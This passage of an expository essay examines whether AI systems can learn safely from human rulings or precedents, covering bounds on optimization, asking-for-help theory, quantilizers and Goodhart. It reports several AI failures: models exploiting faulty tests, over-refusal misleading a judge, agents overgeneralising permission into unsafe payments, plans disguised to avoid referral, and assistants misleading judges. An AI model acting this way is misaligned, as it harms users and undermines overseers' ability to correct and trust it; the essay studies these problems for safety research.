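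These results concern AIs that read past cases as they work. Vaid didn't retrain any of the agents, so the experiments don't show what would happen if developers trained a model on the rejections. The labels came from automatic checks, an AI reviewer or the experimenter, and an agent might give more weight to a human court's rulings. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and not every model behaved the same way. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

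Some models do copy the forbidden acts they read about, so a precedent base that describes those acts in full could still be risky. Its maintainers could publish the verdict and the reason but leave out working details, such as the code that beat the test. Vaid proposes a related experiment to test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading.

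## Whether rulings can keep pace with optimization

The extension rule stays fixed between updates, however often people revise it. The dispute is therefore partly about how hard the AI optimizes against the rule in each interval and how much people correct the rule before the next one begins. A mathematical result from 2026 connects these two rates.

### How much optimization a set of judgments can support

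Aouad and colleagues imagine a large collection of possible answers. Each has a true score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes some of the answers relevant, each with probability *p*, so *p* measures how much prompts overlap. If *p* is 1, every answer people have judged is a candidate for every prompt. If *p* is 0.01, only one in a hundred is. People make *M* comparisons between answers, and the system may then move up to *K* nats from its original behaviour. Whatever method it uses, its average true score can rise by at most

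σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Whichever is smaller, *K* or the logarithm, sets the limit.

The limit from *K* holds however good the judgments are. The original system knows nothing about the true scores, so very high scores are rare in its output, and making them common costs nats. A standard inequality puts a price on this. For any positive number *t*,

*t* × gain ≤ *K* + *t*²σ²/2.

Dividing by *t* and choosing the value that gives the tightest limit, *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, leaves a gain of at most σ√(2*K*).

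The limit from *M* holds however hard the system optimizes. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the current prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those brings only an average score. The system can do no better than find the best of the relevant answers people have judged, and the highest of *N* normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts where none of the judged answers is any good.)

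If σ and *p* are both 1, the gain is at most about 3.9 with a thousand comparisons and about 5.4 with a million. Solving the formula for the number of comparisons gives the threshold below which the judgments, rather than the optimization, limit the gain.

| Optimization (nats) | Comparisons needed | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.6 million | 5.5 |
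| 20 | 240 million | 6.3 |

Each further nat requires 2.72 times as many comparisons. If *p* is 0.01, every number in the middle column is a hundred times larger.

This makes it hard to keep up by ruling at a steady pace. Suppose people make 10,000 comparisons a month. These support 9.9 nats of optimization after one month, 12.4 after a year, and 13.1 after two years, so the second year adds only 0.7. If the AI's optimization grew by a nat a month, people would have to nearly triple their total number of comparisons every month. The flattening gains that Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds of retraining are at least consistent with this.

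The formula gives a limit on how much the AI can improve. In this model, an answer nobody has judged is on average as good as the original system's answers, so optimizing past the limit wastes effort but does no harm. Explaining the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured requires another assumption, such as errors that grow with distance from the data.

A developer also can't always reach the limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that a good set of comparisons gets within a constant factor of it. Their construction picks about √(2*M*) answers and compares every pair once. With a thousand comparisons, a developer can fully rank 44 answers this way. The best of 44 is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with the limit of 3.9.

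### What the experiments support

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to compare answers to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Then they drafted up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used the proxies to choose among them, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any number of drafts.

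These peaks closely followed a curve of the form *a* + *b*√(log *M*). The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the gold model's labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when added noise reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in *M* explained only 57%.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. For that same proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The square root fitted clearly better for the larger proxies with exact labels. *a* and *b* were free to take any value, so the fits also don't test the ceiling.

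The experiments covered only moderate optimization, since choosing the best of 8,192 drafts gives a KL divergence of about 8 nats from the original model. The researchers imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a language model against the proxies. They found each peak by consulting the gold model, whereas a developer without one has to guess when to stop. No people judged the answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave that test to future work.

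The table's figures for nats are also easy to misread, because reinforcement learning often adds nats through changes that affect neither score. The language models in Wolf and colleagues' experiment moved hundreds of nats, but most of that movement couldn't have brought any improvement, so it doesn't mean the models needed an astronomical number of judgments to be safe.

### When too little information leads to catastrophe

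Aouad and colleagues raise a more alarming possibility, citing Marklund and colleagues, who compare two kinds of ignorant AI. One acts at random, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there, and is useless but harmless. The other is extremely capable and pursues a randomly chosen goal, so it rearranges the world into a state that probably excludes what people value. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

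Their main theorem concerns an objective that developers fix before the AI learns about its environment. To keep a very capable AI above the threshold, the objective must contain at least *D*/*a* bits of information about what people want. Here *a* is the AI's chance of bringing about whichever particular outcome is easiest to reach, and *D* is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal yields 0.01, including an allowance for variation. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons.

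Most of that burden comes from preparing for a huge number of situations. In the simplest version of the proof, the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the AI will be able to reach only one group, which nobody knows in advance. The AI then picks the outcome in that group that scores highest on its objective. To meet a threshold of 0.5, the top-scoring outcome has to be safe in at least half of the groups on average, whereas with a random goal it would be safe in only about one group in a hundred. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list of alternatives might have millions or billions of entries.

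This proof offers some encouragement to defenders of learning from rulings. If people could rule after learning which group was reachable, they would only have to identify a safe outcome in that group, which takes a few bits instead of millions. Marklund and colleagues don't analyse updating, but their simple case suggests why updating could make a large difference. People would still have to rule before the AI acted.

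Both papers treat the values of different options as independent, but ignorance is harmless in one and disastrous in the other because they make different assumptions about ordinary behaviour. Aouad and colleagues assume that the original system is no better than a random pick from the available answers, while Marklund and colleagues assume that inaction is far better than most of what a capable AI could bring about. The first assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot choosing among drafts of a story, and the second for an agent that can alter the safety thresholds of an electricity grid.

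Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information developers can convey, some objective, optimized to a limited degree, does better than the benign baseline, provided that some of the equally uninformed policies would turn out better than others. Developers who are short of rulings could therefore make the AI optimize less instead of hurrying the judges. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable amount of optimization exists, not how much that is.

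### How far the mathematics applies to precedents

A system of precedent depends on rulings that carry over to similar cases. If options are independent, rulings don't carry over, and a judgment that 20 reminders are too many provides no information about 19. In the clinic example, by contrast, three accurate scores and a curve of the right form gave the value of every possible number of reminders, though they gave no information about phone calls. When rulings carry over in this way, the number people need depends on how often the AI gains a new kind of action, not on how many options it searches.

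Some kinds of generalization help much less. Marklund and colleagues consider outcomes that fall into clusters, where learning the value of one outcome reveals the value of its whole cluster but nothing about other clusters. This kind of generalization reduces the information an objective needs only if an AI is more likely to be able to reach a cluster than any single outcome in it. If similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together, the objective needs almost as much information as before. Clusters can also replace answers in Aouad and colleagues' model. This may raise *p*, but *p* can't exceed 1, so the figures in the table would still apply.

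Darmon and Reed report that Meta's Oversight Board's decisions on posts applied only to other posts with "identical content with parallel context", so each ruling covered almost no other cases. A court that followed this practice would be close to the mathematicians' worst case.

Aouad and colleagues also assume that developers choose all the comparisons before seeing any results. Using earlier results to choose later comparisons is more efficient. A thousand comparisons are enough for a knockout tournament among 1,001 answers, the best of which is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.2 from ranking 44 answers in full. A tournament would be less reliable, though, if the judges made mistakes. People can also concentrate on answers that suit the prompt, which in effect raises *p* to 1. But as long as values are independent, even well-chosen comparisons can't exceed the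 ceiling of 3.9, because they involve at most 2,000 answers.

There is evidence that choosing comparisons during training helps in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a fixed dataset wastes expensive human feedback because it can't adapt as the system's outputs change. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind method that uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose comparisons. The method updates both the reward model and the language model as judgments come in. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, it matched ordinary training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect a million judgments to match a billion, but this is an extrapolation. The method also changed several things at once, so the choice of comparisons may not account for all of the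 gain.

In Aouad and colleagues' formula, making each judgment ten times as useful supports another 2.3 nats of optimization, and making it a thousand times as useful supports another 6.9. These gains are valuable, but an AI whose optimization kept growing would use them up.

Giving reasons for rulings might help more. A comparison conveys at most one bit, while a written opinion can state which features mattered and rule out many extension rules at once. When people explained that reversibility alone justified moving a meeting, the reason model of precedent settled four of the email assistant's eight cases instead of two. The theorems don't show that an AI will understand such an explanation correctly, but they also don't rule out that a few hundred good opinions could replace a great many comparisons.

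### How many rulings people can make

Crowd workers can supply tens of thousands of quick comparisons, as Anthropic's early experiments showed, but considered rulings are much scarcer. The Oversight Board issued fewer than 250 in over five years, by Darmon and Reed's count. It started slowly, with 20 decisions from more than a million appeals between October 2020 and December 2021, according to Arab News. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 65 decisions and 558,235 appeals, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. Only 32 of the 65 were standard decisions, which involve an in-depth review. Of the rest, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta has already reversed its decision about a post, and two were expedited.

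Other bodies are much faster. European law lets users take disputes with social media platforms to independent settlement bodies. Darmon and Reed write that one of these, User Rights, reviews several thousand cases a year and explains each decision in detail. Another, Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the user won by default. An AI could learn nothing from these default decisions about what people find acceptable, because nobody judged the content. The remaining 2,907 decisions, in which somebody did review the content, are still about 45 times the Oversight Board's output in 2024.

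Appeals Centre Europe mostly checks whether a platform followed its existing policies, whereas the Oversight Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. An AI court would need to do both kinds of work, issuing many routine rulings to show how its principles apply and a few major ones to resolve conflicts between them.

If each ruling counted as a single comparison, with *p* equal to 1, the Oversight Board's 65 decisions would support 4.9 nats of optimization, and Appeals Centre Europe's 2,907 would support 8.7. Deciding cases 45 times as fast would therefore raise the largest possible gain by only a third. This calculation underestimates the Oversight Board's contribution, because its opinions contain far more than one bit each. But a developer who reduced them to bare verdicts would lose that extra information and have far too few verdicts to train a reward model like those of Gao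 and colleagues.

### The delay before a ruling takes effect

Before a ruling can correct an AI, somebody must notice the problem, judges must decide the case, and developers must put the decision into practice. Each stage can cause delays. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue a decision. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* explains that the Board issues expedited decisions within 30 days of accepting a case, and that Meta has 60 days to respond to a recommendation. Putting a recommendation into practice can take much longer. In its first year, the Board asked Meta for a crisis protocol, which Meta created in August 2022.

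The Oversight Board writes in that review that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. According to the Board's 2024 report, which tracks progress up to August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of 317 recommendations and partly implemented 47. The 75% figure also includes work in progress and measures that Meta reported without publishing evidence. An AI court inside a developer should have less trouble getting its decisions adopted, but the developer would still need to check that those decisions had changed the AI's behaviour.

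A live precedent base removes most of the delay at the last stage. Suppose an email assistant wrongly deletes the photos of ten more people each day, judges take 65 days to rule, and the next model comes out 90 days after that. If the ruling takes effect only through retraining, 1,550 people lose their photos. If the assistant can look up the ruling the day it appears, the number falls to 650, and an expedited ruling within 30 days would cut it to 300. These figures leave out the time before anyone notices the mistake, which may be the longest delay for mistakes that users can't see.

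Applying rulings quickly also spreads mistaken ones. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that human reviewers have found to break its rules, and its systems automatically remove every copy that appears. In a 2022 case, one bank included a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that broke no rule. The Oversight Board noted that such errors can affect thousands or even millions of posts. Meta has since added a way to detect sudden surges in wrongful removals. A live precedent base would need similar detection, because a bad ruling in it could change an AI's behaviour everywhere on the same day.

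Retraining is slower, but it matters more when the AI learned to exploit the rule during training. Marklund and colleagues note that developers commonly train a system, stop early and then deploy it without further changes. The system may still search among plans after deployment, but most of the optimization has already happened. If the reward model stayed the same during training, its errors went uncorrected for the whole run, however quickly judges rule afterwards. Raychev and colleagues saw one model's true quality peak around step 130. A court that rules monthly can't intervene in a process that goes wrong within hours. A method that updates the reward model during training, like Asghari and colleagues', could, but the updates would have to come from quick judgments, with the court's slower rulings as a check on them.

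### Using AI to help the judges

People rule slowly, so developers could have AI systems do part of the work. In Darmon and Reed's court, AI would sort the complaints but people would write the rulings. Developers could go further by training an AI judge on human rulings and letting it decide cases itself.

Critics object that the AI judge is also a learned rule, with its own errors that the AI it judges can exploit. Aouad and colleagues' theorem makes part of this objection precise, because its ceiling applies to anything a developer computes from the human comparisons. Suppose an AI judge learns from a thousand human comparisons and then produces a million verdicts. In their model, these verdicts add no information about what people want, so the ceiling stays at 3.9 instead of rising to 5.4.

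The theorem leaves out the extensive knowledge that a real AI judge also gains from its training text. That knowledge can make the judge's verdicts worth more than the rulings it learned from, but only where it leads to the decisions people would make, and in edge cases the only way to confirm that is to ask people. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model that learned to refuse ordinary requests misled a judge much larger than itself.

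Sorting complaints is a smaller job than judging them, but sorting mistakes are harder to notice. Imagine that 550,000 complaints include 100 that reveal a new way of exploiting the rule, and that the sorting model passes 90 to the judges. If people checked a random 1,000 of the discarded complaints, they would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the other ten. Missing those ten matters little if they resemble the 90, but a lot if they are all of one kind that the sorting model overlooks because it shares a blind spot with the AI it monitors. Darmon and Reed's suggestion of waiting until a minimum number of users have raised an issue would save work, but it would also delay rulings on rare failures.

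Some help is easier to check. An assistant could search the records of a disputed deletion and tell the judges that the user had no other copies of the photos. The judges could verify this without trusting the assistant's view of whether the deletion was acceptable, and their ruling would come closer to the one they would give with full information. They would still depend on the assistant to mention all the relevant facts. A second assistant, built on a different model and asked to find what the first left out, would reduce the risk of omissions if the two models didn't tend to miss the same things.

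## Cases that must be decided before a ruling exists

With faster rulings, fewer people lose their photos to the email assistant, but the first person still does. When nobody can undo a mistake, the ruling has to come before the AI acts. *Referral* means the AI stops to ask for one.

The step at which the AI asks matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. In one set of tests, seven language models cancelled a user's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By then, asking the user could no longer save the original booking.

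### Learning when to ask

An AI can refer an edge case for a ruling only if it recognizes that the case is one. Unless people write down exactly when it must ask, the AI also has to learn when to ask, and what it learns may be wrong in unfamiliar cases.

The flight example comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out, while the other had a single change that made acting wrong, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. A model scored only if it acted in the first and declined or asked in the second, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but held back in only 59% of the others.

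The models held back no more reliably when a task would change something (58.5%) than when it only asked for information (61.8%). A lack of warning was not always the problem. When the reason to stop came up during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the model had received that reason in a tool's output. The leading labs have since released newer models, but recognizing an edge case may be harder than these tests, because the reason to stop is that no existing ruling is close to the case, and the task itself may show nothing wrong.

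Models can also overextend rulings about when to ask. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, gave models low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the model wrote itself a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave it simulated high-stakes tasks in which it should have checked with the user or run a safety check. Without notes, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. In one case, permission from a clean-up job led to a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

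A model acting as judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. When the models saw the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, they acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes. This suggests that a precedent base should store the facts of each case and not just a one-line summary, though full records don't solve the problem. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out harmful effects, so the rates don't estimate how often such effects occur in ordinary use.

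Training can make an AI more reluctant to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) argues that rewarding agents for completed tasks favours acting over holding back. It recommends giving agents an easy way to ask the user, requiring confirmation for irreversible or broad actions, and enforcing some limits outside the model. For example, an email program could block permanent deletion until the user confirms. Such a limit doesn't depend on the AI's judgment, but it covers only actions listed in advance.

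### A mathematical model of asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask when an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes without asking constantly. At each step the agent sees a situation *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action *y* has a payoff μ(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

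μ(*x*₁, *y*₁) × μ(*x*₂, *y*₂) × … × μ(*x*_T, *y*_T).

Most learning theory adds payoffs, so good results later can make up for a disaster, which isn't possible when payoffs are multiplied. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's product for the same situations. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

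To learn anything about new situations, it needs some link between them and old ones. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's answer for a similar case is nearly as good as the answer for the case at hand. If *m*(*x*) is what the mentor would do in situation *x*, then for any other situation *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′),

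where *L* is a fixed number. If *L* is 0.1 and two cases are 0.02 apart, using the answer from one in the other adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. According to the paper's negative theorem, if an agent asks the mentor less and less often as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

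To see why, imagine that situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the safe action varies between sections without any pattern. With *L* = 1, the wrong action can carry a risk of up to 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Suppose the agent meets a million situations spread evenly along the line and asks for a ruling 1,000 times. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it will be wrong in about half of them. It will then take about 450,000 wrong actions and have about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

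With a million sections, local generalization would make each mistake so minor that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of getting through. The agent does badly when there are too many sections to ask about but few enough that its mistakes add up.

The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor approves payments up to some limit, but doesn't know the limit. When the mentor approves $500, the agent learns that the mentor would approve every smaller payment too. The *VC dimension* measures this kind of simplicity. It is the largest number of cases for which the class allows every combination of answers. It is 1 for the payment limit, because no policy in that class approves the larger of two payments and refuses the smaller. For the line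 with 10,000 sections, it is 10,000.

If the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places, regret and the rate of asking both go to zero as runs get longer. (A stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, removes the need for the condition on situations.) The algorithm that achieves this has two parts:

- The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one with a high weight. Occasionally it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
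- Before acting, it looks for the nearest past case in which the mentor chose the action it now proposes. If even that case is too far away, it asks.

The first part makes mistakes rare, and the second keeps each one from doing much harm, because local generalization limits the damage when a close precedent supports the action. Without local generalization, one departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this is impossible in general, even for a class with finite VC dimension.

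### When a step changes everything that follows

The 2024 model judges the agent only in the situations it meets. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what this leaves out. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Once it is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so an agent judged only in that situation is doing as well as possible.

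The 2025 paper instead compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. The agent cannot restart, and it may never see the same state twice. Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, the agent's average shortfall per step still goes to zero, and so does its rate of asking.

The proof builds methods for harder problems from methods for easier ones. It starts with a learner that receives the right answer after every choice, then adapts it to receive answers only when it asks. Adding a rule to ask in unfamiliar states produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. The final step needs no new algorithm, because an agent that can avoid catastrophe under any payoffs that satisfy local generalization must also stay close to the states the mentor would have reached, and so earns nearly the same reward as the mentor.

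The rate of asking may fall very slowly, though. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a state, the upper limit on the share of steps with a question, over *T* steps, shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). Ignoring constant factors, that gives 3% after a million steps when *n* = 1, but 53% when *n* = 10. Reaching 1% with *n* = 10 would take 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and that a set of answers collected beforehand could improve these figures a great deal. An existing precedent base might serve as that set.

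### What the theorems require of a system of precedent

In a system of precedent, the judges would be the mentor. The theorems assume that the mentor's policy never changes, but courts sometimes overrule themselves, and different panels may decide an open case differently.

Regret also measures the agent only against the mentor. If the judges would approve a disaster, an agent with zero regret could cause it.

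To assume a known, learnable class, somebody must describe a family of possible rules that includes the judges' own. The 64 rules that fit the email assistant's first two rulings allow every combination of answers on the other six cases, so a ruling on one doesn't help predict the others. The a fortiori requirement leaves three rules, and then one ruling may settle both open cases. If judges say the assistant must check even before a deletion the user asked for, it must also check before one that nobody asked for. But if the judges' rule is outside the family, the guarantee no longer applies.

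The measure of distance is probably the hardest requirement. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped above 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know how the measure works, but it must calculate the distance to the nearest relevant precedent perfectly. Case Law Grounding estimates similarity with an embedding model, which could easily place deleting temporary files next to deleting someone's only copies of their photos.

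If developers learn this measure from data, the critics can make the same argument about it. Unlike the agent in the theorems, which only tries to do what the mentor would do, an AI rewarded for finishing tasks without interruptions has a reason to exploit errors in the measure. It could learn to describe unfamiliar plans in familiar terms to avoid having to ask. The theorems therefore support referral mainly for AIs that imitate their judges, rather than those that search for high scores.

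*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical agent that optimizes but hands control to a mentor as soon as an event fits a simple description of a catastrophe. This helps if the event is an early sign, such as an agent loosening the first safety threshold on an electricity grid, but not if the event is the blackout itself. No computer could run the agent exactly, and the agent might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

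Finally, the mentor in these models answers at once. A court can take weeks or months, so an AI that needs an answer today would have to ask its user or a reviewer on duty. Even then, it needs something safe to do while it waits. Leaving photos where they are is safe, but leaving a fault on an electricity grid unrepaired may not be.

### Using the rule without maximizing it

Judges can't answer every question, so an AI will still have to use its extension rule in some cases without a ruling. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the two extremes for decisions based on uncertain predictions: never acting, which is safe but useless, and maximizing expected benefit, which risks severe losses. Developers can choose a policy between these extremes.

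The most cautious option is to act only where precedent forces the answer, as in Horty's result model, and to refer everything else. This greatly reduces usefulness at first. In the earlier example with 20 factors, one ruling settled about one case in a thousand, so with a new precedent base nearly every case would go to the judges. This option also depends on the list of factors being complete. If nobody listed the absence of other copies as a factor, a ruling that allowed one deletion could force approval of a much worse one.

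A looser option is to stay near approved behaviour, for example by adding points to a plan's score for being familiar. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that such mixtures of optimization and imitation can still do unlimited harm. An AI that maximizes the combined score will typically choose the same action every time. If that action has a hidden flaw, the points for familiarity don't limit the damage.

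A cap on KL divergence has a related weakness, because it limits the average change in behaviour, not the change in any single action. An AI could raise the probability of a disastrous plan from one in a million to one in a hundred while adding less than 0.1 nats of divergence.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that limits every action separately. A *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people usually do in similar situations. It ranks these actions by their scores and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, giving each action its original relative weight. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If every action has some hidden cost of zero or more, then

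expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that sampling from the top 10% of a trusted distribution does at most 10 times as much harm on average as sampling from the whole distribution, and sampling from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 past schedules written by its staff. Patients got one reminder a week in 5,000 of them, two in 4,000, and five in 999. In the last one, somebody mistyped and sent 20. The AI ranks the schedules with its original faulty rule, which gives 0.82 points per reminder, so the mistyped schedule ranks first.

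| Share of schedules sampled (*q*) | Chance of sending 20 reminders | Rule's average score | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies the staff) | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 5.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.01% | Certain | 16.4 | −20 |

The top 10% does much better than the staff did, even though the rule is wrong. But the rule's score keeps rising as *q* shrinks, so a developer who sees only that score gets no warning of when to stop. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this objection, describing *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

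This safety also limits originality. If the staff would think of a brilliant plan once in a million tries, a quantilizer with *q* = 10% will choose it at most once in 100,000. To raise that limit, a developer must lower *q*, which raises the maximum chance of a disaster by the same factor.

The guarantee also requires the rule to err mainly in one direction. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the rule may overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount. Otherwise, large hidden benefits could cancel large hidden harms in the staff's average, and the quantilizer might select only the harms. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that unlimited errors in both directions are the realistic assumption for a fully general AI, because its actions can have complex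 effects far into the future. Quantilizers may still suit narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Systems that simply maximized a flawed score found tricks, such as trapping the pinball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers beat them on the true objective in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 1%, was also clearly better than plain imitation of human players at hopping. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee.

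Repeated decisions are another difficulty. If an AI samples from the top 10% ten times, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 billion times as likely as it was when people made the decisions. This matters when actions are harmless on their own but harmful together. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that the harms are independent.

Precedents don't readily supply the trusted distribution. Cases reach judges because somebody objected or was unsure, so a precedent base overrepresents disputes. Developers could instead use records of what people normally do and remove whatever judges have rejected. But in an edge case there may be no normal behaviour to copy, and a model would have to predict what people would do, which brings back the problem of extending old cases to new ones.

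### Keeping uncertainty in the objective

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) proposes changing what the AI maximizes instead of how hard it maximizes. People give the AI their best description of what they want, *W*, and a description of how *W* might be wrong, Δ. The AI then treats a correction as one example of what people care about, not a complete list.

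Armstrong imagines a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses one point per turn and 100 points for running over a baby. If those are the only penalties, it avoids the baby but crushes vases. Now suppose people also tell it that they value about one in six of the unfamiliar objects, and that crushing a valued one loses 10 points. The best route takes nine turns and crushes two unfamiliar objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3. The robot accepts some risk but detours around most of the objects, although nobody has ruled on any of them.

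People may understate their uncertainty. In a second version, they actually value one object in three, but they first say one in twelve, then correct this to one in nine and finally to one in six. The robot sees that every correction was upward and moves to one in three by itself. Avoiding an object is then worth a detour of up to 3.3 turns instead of 1.7, so the robot takes a longer route and risks only one object. Similarly, if judges keep finding harms that earlier rulings missed, an AI learning from a precedent base could become more careful in areas where they haven't ruled yet.

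But the robot has to crush objects and hear people complain before it learns how much they underestimate. The method therefore depends on some early mistakes that people can tolerate. It also needs Δ to include the right kinds of error. In Armstrong's example, some objects are valuable only in pairs, and a robot that values each object separately could never learn this. The AI may also have to allow for concerns that people haven't thought of yet, and Armstrong admits that some of these might not fit into its model.

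The loss of usefulness could be permanent. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objects that an AI that never resolves its uncertainty could waste enormous resources on things people might value but don't. It might even resist people's attempts to work out what they want, since their goals would then differ from its own. Dai concludes that people would need a reliable way to shut it down, and that the shutdown mechanism would provide most of the safety. Armstrong replies that the loss can be worth accepting if maximizing a single best guess would probably end badly, especially if extra resources matter less to people the more they already have.

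## Whether the way of learning from rulings is itself a fixed objective

When judges rule on phone calls, the clinic's AI changes its extension rule, but the procedure that turns a ruling into a change stays as its developers wrote it. Critics can therefore make the same objection to the procedure. Even if the extension rule never becomes fixed, the developers chose the procedure in advance, and a flaw in it can survive any number of rulings because the AI uses it to learn from every one.

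### A procedure that misreads every ruling

The email assistant could treat the judges' approval in a ruling as evidence about what is good for the user, while allowing that judges are sometimes wrong, or it could treat their approval as the goal. The two readings give the same result in nearly every case. They differ mainly when the judges lack a fact, such as that the deleted photos were the only copies.

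Unfortunately, the approval reading fits the record better. Suppose there are 100 rulings, and the assistant misled the judges in two of them. A learner that takes approval as the goal, and knows what persuades judges, can predict all 100. A learner that looks for the user's good, and expects judges to err 2% of the time, has to count two rulings as mistakes. It gives the whole record a probability of

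0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02² ≈ 1 in 18,000,

so the rulings favour the approval reading by 18,000 to 1. With 1,000 rulings, 20 of them misled, the odds pass 10⁴² to 1.

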